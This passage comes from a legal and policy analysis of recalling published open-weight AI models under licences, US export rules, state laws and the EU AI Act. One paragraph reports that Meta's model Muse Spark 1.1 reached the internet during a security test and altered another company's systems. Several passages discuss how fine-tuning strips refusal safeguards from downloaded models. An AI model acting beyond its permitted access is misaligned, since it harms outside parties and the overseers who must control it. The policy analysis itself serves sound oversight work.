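| Downloads shown on the page | 410,074 |
| Lasting copies, if 1% of downloads become one | about 4,101 |
| Copies left, if holders delete 99% of those on request | about 41 |

Someone could repost the model from any one of the 41 remaining copies. If only one download in a thousand had become a lasting copy, about four would remain. If 1% of downloads became lasting copies, as originally assumed, about 99.98% of holders would have to delete theirs to reduce the expected number left to one.

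A 99% response is also very optimistic. Z.ai could not check whether the holders who replied had told the truth. The people who kept their copies would not be a random sample, because a warning that the model was dangerous would make it more attractive to someone planning an attack. European law allows an official recall order, which would carry penalties, but the order would still have to reach everyone who still had a copy.

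### Copyright, takedown notices and licences

Developers sometimes point to their licences as protection against misuse. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open weights, Meta cited its acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. A developer would normally rely on copyright or contract to enforce such rules against someone who already has a copy.

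Copyright may not cover weights. American law protects works by human authors, and an algorithm sets the weights during training. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are largely uncopyrightable, partly because courts could see them as purely functional. The law firm Sidley Austin reaches a similar view in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, reporting that, as of mid-2026, no American decision had squarely established copyright in a model's weights and that developers mainly rely on trade secrets and contracts.

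Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer gives up that protection for weights it publishes. Meta might have had a trade secret claim against whoever leaked LLaMA, but a much weaker one against the thousands of people who found the files later. In Europe, copyright in weights is also doubtful. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers whether the EU's separate database right, which has no equivalent in the United States, could apply instead.

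A takedown notice can get material removed from a website even when the copyright is uncertain. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a proper notice is generally protected from liability for having hosted it. GitHub could therefore comply with Meta's notice without waiting for a court to decide whether Meta owned any copyright in LLaMA. However, a notice does not require people who have already downloaded the material to delete it.

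The sender of a takedown request also needs a plausible claim to the model, and the rights can be unclear when several companies helped make it. In 2022, Hugging Face received a takedown request for Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5 page. Hugging Face did not know what Runway and Stability AI had agreed, so it flagged the model's rights as disputed in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on that page. The page stayed up for almost two more years, until Runway withdrew the model.

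A developer that publishes a model under a permissive licence usually gives up the right to object when others redistribute it. Apache 2.0 grants each recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence that allows redistribution. The people who reposted WizardLM-2 could therefore say that Microsoft's own researchers had given them permission. Microsoft might have replied that the researchers had no authority to publish the model without the safety board's approval, but the copies are still online.

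Google kept more rights over the Gemma models released before Gemma 4, which has a separate licence. The *Gemma Terms of Use* reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google reasonably believes that someone is breaking the rules. Google can also end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete every copy. Google can restrict use remotely on a service it runs, but it cannot do so for a file on someone else's disk. Because the duty to delete applies only after a breach, these terms would not let Google demand a model back from a user who had followed them, even if it discovered that the model was dangerous.

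The restrictions in Kimi K3's licence mainly target companies that sell access to the model. Interconnected says that almost all cloud platforms that do this already exceed the licence's revenue threshold. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, companies that use the model only internally do not have to sign a separate agreement or display its name. Anyone who obtains a copy from any source may also pass the licence's rights on to others.

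Moonshot could sue a large cloud company but not an anonymous person running Kimi K3 at home, and a stricter licence would not change that. Someone who got the files from a stranger could also argue that they never agreed to any contract.

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use. Developers had only suspended some accounts on hosted services. Henderson and Lemley also wrote that federal copyright law may override contract claims used to recreate copyright where none exists.

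They don't think all of this is bad, because enforceable terms could also stop honest researchers from testing a model or keep competitors out of the market, and a private company would decide which uses were acceptable. They would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, although they accept that unenforceable terms leave developers with fewer tools against misuse.

### What withdrawal does achieve

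Casper and colleagues write that a model can still become much less accessible when its developer stops offering it. People who follow an old link to the model's official page get an error message, and programs that download the model from that address stop working. Some users will look for another copy, as aki0327 did, while others will switch to a newer model. Someone who generates abusive images on impulse may not bother to look for a replacement.

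Takedown requests have more effect when hosts cooperate. GitHub removed 403 projects after one notice from Meta, while Hugging Face left up copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that anyone could find with a simple search. If the main hosts had agreed to block exact copies and known derivatives, Thiel might have come closer to his goal of stopping the model's distribution.

The developer of a withdrawn model also stops fixing faults and publishing instructions, and the model gradually becomes outdated. Comfy-Org tells visitors that Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several major generations out of date and that it keeps the files for purposes such as testing old software. WizardLM-2 has 9,808 monthly downloads, compared with more than three million for gpt-oss-120b, although it would have lost most of its users to newer models even without the withdrawal. Outdated models can still cause harm. An image generator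 from 2022 can produce illegal images, and a hacking model remains useful for as long as people run the software it can attack.

Businesses have more reason than individuals to stop using a withdrawn model. Their customers may ask why they rely on a model its maker has disowned, and their lawyers may worry about unclear rights. A company that built a product on the leaked LLaMA, for example, would have had to explain why it was using a model that Meta had licensed only for research. This pressure is weaker when the licence is permissive, as it was for WizardLM-2. Featherless went on selling access to that model for years.

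## American law: published weights fall outside the main controls

Microsoft and Runway could delete their own pages, but neither copyright nor a licence let them remove other people's copies. Governments have stronger powers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export rules to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But those rules do not cover public information, which includes almost any model that anyone can download. Since 2024, federal officials and state legislators have written several new rules for advanced AI. Most either exempt published weights or give the developer duties that it can carry out only before release.

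### What counts as published

The American Export Administration Regulations apply only to items that are "subject to" them, and section 734.7 excludes published technology and software. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through public libraries, open conferences or websites that anyone can visit.

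Kimi K3 easily fits this description, since anyone can download it and its licence lets them pass it on. Meta's first LLaMA did not fit while Meta offered it only to approved researchers. Its status became less clear after the weights leaked, because section 734.7 does not specify who must make the material public.

Once an item is published, the export regulations no longer cover it. BIS, the bureau that administers them, can no longer require a licence for it, so a letter like the one Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent to Anthropic would not apply to it. Separate provisions restrict the help that Americans may give to foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence agencies, even when that help involves items outside the regulations. An American engineer who set up Kimi K3 for a Chinese intelligence agency could therefore break the law, although the agency could download the model without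 anyone needing an export licence.

The exclusion makes sense for most information. A licence can keep technology from a foreign buyer only if the buyer has no other way to get it, and scientists could hardly work if they needed permission to publish. But BIS has made two exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. BIS could try to add a third exception for the weights of dangerous models.

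An exception of this kind would stop law-abiding American developers from publishing such weights without a licence. It would do much less about copies already in circulation. The government faced this problem with gun files in May 2013, when the State Department, then responsible for such files, ordered Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable plastic pistol. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed up on file-sharing sites. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) concludes that export controls have historically worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones.

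### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration created the first export control specifically for model weights, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including some trained abroad on American chips. Few if any developers had reached that scale. But as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the control had a broad exclusion for models whose weights were public.

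BIS explained that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since controlling them would achieve little when people could download a better model. As open-weight models improved, fewer closed models would therefore have remained under control. A Chinese company could have ended the licence requirement for an American company's weights by publishing a stronger model.

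The control had almost no practical effect. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5 a year later, Lawfare said this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

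### The advice to monitor

The exclusion in the January 2025 rule matched the advice of another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In July 2024, NTIA published a study of open weights that President Biden had requested. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to some models.

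NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. But *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's study, warns that rival countries could learn from open models how to build their own, and could use open models for military and intelligence work. This could "undercut the aim" of American controls on chips. Those controls make it harder for rivals to train powerful models, but rivals can download open ones instead.

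Monitoring was a reasonable choice in 2024, when the best open-weight models could do much less than today's. However, it works poorly if the evidence comes from a model that is already public. If officials learn in March that criminals are using a model published in January, they can tighten the rules for the next release, but the January model remains available. To prevent that harm, they would have needed to see the warning signs in tests before publication.

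Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but went further than Biden in supporting open weights. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, his administration encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and hoped that these would become standards around the world.

### The 2026 testing framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before their release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by saying that his administration refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.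 On June 12, however, Lutnick required an export licence for two advanced models.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials presented the testing framework on August 4 at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. Meanwhile, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.

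The framework leaves out open-weight models, and a clause specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials told American companies the same applied to their Chinese competitors' models.

Commentators outside the government have offered several explanations for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration wants more American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association, which were responding to officials' hints that Chinese open-weight models might face export controls and other restrictions. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells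 chips to people who run other developers' open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the framework was presented.

In a letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August, other companies argued more broadly that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on, and that American leadership in AI depends on more than one frontier model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

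Leaving out Chinese developers also makes practical sense, because the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot AI and Alibaba have little reason to give the government an unreleased model. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This doesn't explain the exemption for American open-weight developers, who could submit their weights 30 days before publishing them as easily as Anthropic can submit a hosted model.

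MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, uses Meta to show how odd the exemption is. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 would face. If anything, the case for testing before release is stronger for the open-weight version, because Meta could not correct it afterwards.

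Such tests would tell the government something useful if they measured what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards. A common objection is that testing is pointless because users can remove the safeguards, but this applies only to tests of the safeguards themselves. MacCarthy answers that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. His answer is only partly convincing, since the host of a closed model can discover and stop an attack on its safeguards.

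The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open-weight models later. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether anything has changed.

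Waiting for open-weight models to reach the frontier could also mean waiting too long. If the gap in hacking skills that AISI measured in mid-2026 persists, an open-weight model could match a closed model that worried the government half a year earlier but still trail the frontier, because closed models would have improved since. Using a fixed level of dangerous capability as the threshold would avoid this problem.

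### Shutdown duties and state law

In 2024, California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models that required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". In the version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February, this included all copies of a model and all models derived from it. Open-weight developers objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener then narrowed the definition, so the final bill required a shutdown ability only for training and for models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

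The change made the duty possible to meet but left it with no effect on published copies. For those copies, the bill relied on what developers did before release. Developers had to test for the risk that someone would modify the model after training, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also kept some responsibility for modified versions until someone else had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning.

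Many supporters of open weights opposed these duties even after Wiener's change. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about transparency. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights counts as deployment. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each model by the time it is released. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of "unreleased model weights". SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for released weights and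 imposes no shutdown duty.

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. OpenAI can look for incidents in the logs of its hosted models. But it will learn that someone has misused gpt-oss on a private machine only if the police, a journalist or the user makes the misuse public. The duty applies to both hosted and open-weight models, but it will probably produce far fewer reports about open-weight ones.

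New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped the release of a dangerous open-weight model while the developer still had the only copy. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could discover that a developer had broken its own safety rules before publishing a model, but people would have downloaded the model by the time the auditor found out.

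The 10^26 threshold also leaves out some important open-weight models. Researchers usually estimate training computation as six operations for each weight the model uses, multiplied by the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek used it as the base for R1, the reasoning model that sent American technology shares down the following month.

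### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

If Congress or BIS prohibited developers from publishing some weights, someone would probably challenge the ban under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did.

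Weights are harder to defend as free speech than source code, because an algorithm sets them and nobody can read an idea from a list of billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. Lutnick's private letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for such a system.

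Some commentators want courts to treat AI models themselves as speech. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, an essay on the June shutdown, is sceptical on the grounds that the government already regulates many kinds of speech. The *Corley* decision supports that argument. A narrow ban on models that can do specific, serious harm would have a better chance in court than a general ban on open weights, though it is uncertain how a court would rule on either.

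### The chokepoint argument

Even if the law can't reach every copy of a model, it may be able to reach the businesses people depend on to find and run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are model-sharing websites, cloud companies, chip sellers and companies that build products on open-weight models.

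MacCarthy wants the government to ban dangerous models that fail a safety assessment and to enforce the ban through sites like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares such a ban to laws against child abuse images and pirated films. People still break those laws, but most websites will not host the material, and ordinary users rarely come across it.

Earlier withdrawals partly support MacCarthy. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face because the site chose to keep them, and a legal ban would have removed that choice. But he overstates the case when he writes that bad actors "would have to" use such platforms. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and Chinese developers also post their models on ModelScope, an Alibaba-run site that an American order might not apply to.

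Cloud companies are a promising place to enforce a ban on the largest models, because few people own the computers needed to run them. Just loading Kimi K3 would take 20 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about $500,000 of hardware at early-2025 prices, and the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost $1.6 million. But renting 64 chips at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost $192 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford for a few days.

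To catch people misusing published models, a rule for cloud companies would have to cover quite small customers. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and to be able to shut down the computers they rented. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 64 of them would need about 50 years at full speed to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A person renting 64 chips to run Kimi K3 for a week would not have come close. A lower threshold would cover more misusers, but also thousands of universities and ordinary businesses. The cloud company would still have to work out which model each customer was running, and customers often pay for privacy.

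Export controls on chips can keep some foreign buyers from owning large clusters, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. These controls matter most for the largest models, since others run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). If small models keep improving as fast as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, chip controls will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by perhaps a year, which could still give defenders time to prepare.

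Businesses are the easiest users to influence. Axios reported that the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. Many companies would have dropped the models to avoid that risk. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away so that they can sell the services around them. Governments can restrict those sales even when they cannot restrict the files. But a company that uses a model to process invoices is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, so rules for businesses would do more to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers than to stop attacks.

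### Foreign developers and copies already downloaded

Export rules are poorly suited to Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 because the rules govern what leaves the United States, and these models come from abroad.

The administration has also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which names organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled items without a licence. Listing a company makes it harder for that company to buy American technology, but doesn't make its published files illegal to use. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Americans could still download it from Hugging Face. Axios describes listing as effectively cutting off American access to a developer's models, but Z.ai's case suggests otherwise.

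The department can also prohibit transactions involving foreign technology that threatens the security of American supply chains, and this power fits better. In 2024 it used the power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its products or providing updates in the United States. People who already had the software could legally keep using it, but antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates. An open-weight model keeps working as it did when it was downloaded, so the same kind of ban would put much less pressure on existing users to stop.

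Sanctions might face a further legal obstacle, because the emergency-powers law that presidents normally use for them does not allow restrictions on importing or exporting "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this limit in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is not settled whether weights count as informational materials.

A law could still make it a crime to possess a particular model, as existing law does for child abuse images. Some people would delete their copies, and prosecutors could charge anyone caught with one. But investigators would first have to find the copies, and they might find one on an offline computer only while searching for something else.

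China's government has much more power than America's to stop Chinese developers from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that President Xi Jinping's July speech in favour of open source also called for AI to be secure and controllable. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls that could signal a move away from open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. MacCarthy hopes that the two governments will cooperate on narrow dangers, such as biological weapons, as they already do against child abuse networks. He argues that the United States would have more influence in those talks if it made developers pass its safety reviews before entering the American market. China could prevent the release of a successor to Kimi K3, but it would have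 the same difficulty as the United States in finding the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

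## European law: a power to order recall, and what it could reach

European law goes further than American law. Under the EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can order a model's provider, usually its developer, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even if its weights are public. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse. However, it can give this order only to the provider, and the developer of an open-weight model does not hold the copies other people have downloaded.

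### What the Act means by recall

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. Kimi K3 is a model, and a chatbot that a company builds around it is a system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines recall and withdrawal only for systems. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act's provision on models uses both words without defining them. The Commission would presumably give them the same meanings, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

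Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it works. A developer that deleted its download pages and told users to erase their files could argue that it had recalled the model, even if most users ignored the message. The duty is therefore possible to carry out, unlike the one in the first version of California's SB 1047. But a developer could comply fully while thousands of people kept using the model.

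The definition of recall covers only systems that deployers have. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". A hospital that runs a chatbot based on Kimi K3 is a deployer, but a hobbyist who runs the same chatbot at home is not. Read literally, the definition does not cover the hobbyist's chatbot.

### How the Commission can use the power

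*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that providers comply with their basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million.

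Before asking a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern about a risk at EU level. Article 92 lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. The experts can download an open-weight model's files, so the Commission can gather evidence about it more easily than about a hosted model. Article 93 does not repeat the condition about serious concern for a recall, although a recall is the harsher measure. A provider would probably argue in court that the Commission still needed such evidence.

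The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This works better for a hosted model than for a published one, because the developer of a published model can promise little except to fix the next version.

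### What open-source developers are excused from

The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its paperwork unless their model has what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Exempt developers don't have to document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) or inform companies that build on it, as *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, normally requires. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there, as Article 54 normally requires.

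| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
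| Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must also release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of disqualifying terms, including limiting the model to research or requiring a separate commercial licence for some uses. Apache 2.0, the licence for WizardLM-2, should qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably would not, because it requires large companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

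The guidelines do allow some safety terms. A developer can forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public. It can also verify people's identity before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. Either measure could deter casual misuse.

The exemption assumes that publishing a model already makes it transparent. That is a fair reason to excuse a developer from some documentation, since outsiders can examine the weights themselves. But transparency has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, which is why the exemption ends when a model has systemic risk. The guidelines confirm that an open-source licence does not excuse the developer of such a model from any of the duties in the table.

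### The 10^25 threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the European law covers more models. Some important models still fall below it, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities or effects match those of the most advanced models.

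A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, or that the model presents no systemic risk for some other reason, but it cannot rely on its safeguards. The European Commission says in its guidelines that a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risk, and that the safeguards count only later, when the developer must show how it reduces that risk. This is the right order for open-weight models, since their safeguards may not last a week after release.

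The comparison with the most advanced models is less helpful. Under the guidelines, this standard will rise as models improve, so a developer could argue that an open-weight model six months behind the best hosted ones is no longer among the most advanced, however dangerous it is. Washington's plan to wait until open-weight models reach the frontier has the same weakness. In Europe, the presumption at least puts the burden of proof on the developer.

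Article 55 places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties apply throughout a model's life, but after publishing a model, a developer can do little to meet them beyond continuing to test it, warning users and releasing a safer version. The guidelines also require developers to report the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, but published weights can't be stolen because anyone can already download them.

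### What the Code of Practice asks of developers who publish weights

Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, then use that standard to decide whether to continue developing the model, release it or keep it in use (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

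The chapter does not ban open weights or set separate rules for them. It asks for safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, including fine-tuning, and tells developers to take account of how they plan to release the model. When they test for misuse, they should try to draw out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic misuser could. The security measures protect the weights from theft only until the developer publishes them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and that it therefore encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling users about the risks.

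Removable safeguards can still count under the Code. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists training a model to refuse harmful requests among the Code's examples of safety measures. But if a safeguard has to withstand fine-tuning, refusal training should count for little in a model that anyone can download and retrain. Removing hazardous texts from the training data should count for more, because it is harder to undo. The Code does not set a minimum amount of effort that an attacker should need, so the developer is the first to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to judge them leniently.

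The Code also gives the example of opening access in phases, starting with registered users of a hosted service and widening it if monitoring finds no serious problems. A developer could do this before publishing weights. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its coding subscribers for only three days before it released the weights, which is probably too short to discover much misuse. A trial of several months would reveal more, although users of a hosted service cannot retrain the model as freely as people who have the weights.

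A newer European law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is more lenient about removable safeguards. It amended the AI Act in July to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A developer whose system could foreseeably do this needs reasonable safeguards against it. The test in the law's introductory text is whether those safeguards resist foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". A safeguard that fails only when someone retrains the model might therefore be enough. Under the same text, corrections after release need only be reasonable for the way the developer distributed the system, such as an open-source release. European lawmakers seem to have accepted that a developer cannot correct every published copy. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the Code's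 stricter approach makes more sense.

The Code has limited legal force. The July amendment confirms that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act, and it removes the Commission's power to make the Code apply to everyone. A developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more questions from the AI Office.

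### An order against an open-weight model

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model on 40 trillion tokens of text, and the model uses 50 billion weights to process each token. By the usual estimate, training takes 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. The company sells access to the model in Europe and publishes the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0. Three months later, the AI Office's experts find that a cheaply modified copy can help people with little skill break into hospital networks, and the Commission orders a recall.

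The developer counts as a provider even though it is in Singapore, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, and a free upload is enough. The Commission could order it to stop serving European customers, which would cut off their access as completely as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did. The Commission could also order it to take down its download page or block European visitors, and to warn users and ask them to delete their copies. But the company could not require them to do so, because Apache 2.0 gave them a permanent right to keep and share the model. If the company's annual turnover is €300 million, it could be fined up to €15 million for refusing the order. A developer with no sales or property in Europe might ignore the fine. It would have to appoint a representative in the EU, but that representative would mainly be a contact for the Commission.

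Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to somebody else's site, such as Hugging Face, remains the provider, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to make Hugging Face remove it. The same is true of a user who reposts the files. A provider must have developed the model, or had someone develop it, and put it on the market under its own name, and the user has done neither. The Act's rules for distributors apply to those who supply AI systems, not models. Hugging Face might still remove copies voluntarily, and an official warning about hospital networks would probably persuade it more than Runway's quiet withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides for orders against illegal content, but it is uncertain whether a recall order addressed to the developer would make other people's copies illegal.

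**The cloud host.** A cloud company that rents out access to the unmodified model is not its provider either. If the company sells a chatbot built on the model under its own name, it is the provider of an AI system, and national authorities can order dangerous systems off the market. They would have to act against each product separately, and a chatbot with good filters might be safe enough to stay on the market. A developer has more influence if it requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, as Moonshot AI does, because it could end those agreements. The developer in our example gave up that option when it chose the Apache 2.0 license.

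If a developer clearly excludes Europe from the start, the guidelines instead treat a company that builds the model into a European product as the model's provider. The Commission could order that company to stop, and the company would also take on the duties the developer had avoided.

According to the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. A company that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models,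 and the Commission can order it to recall its own version.

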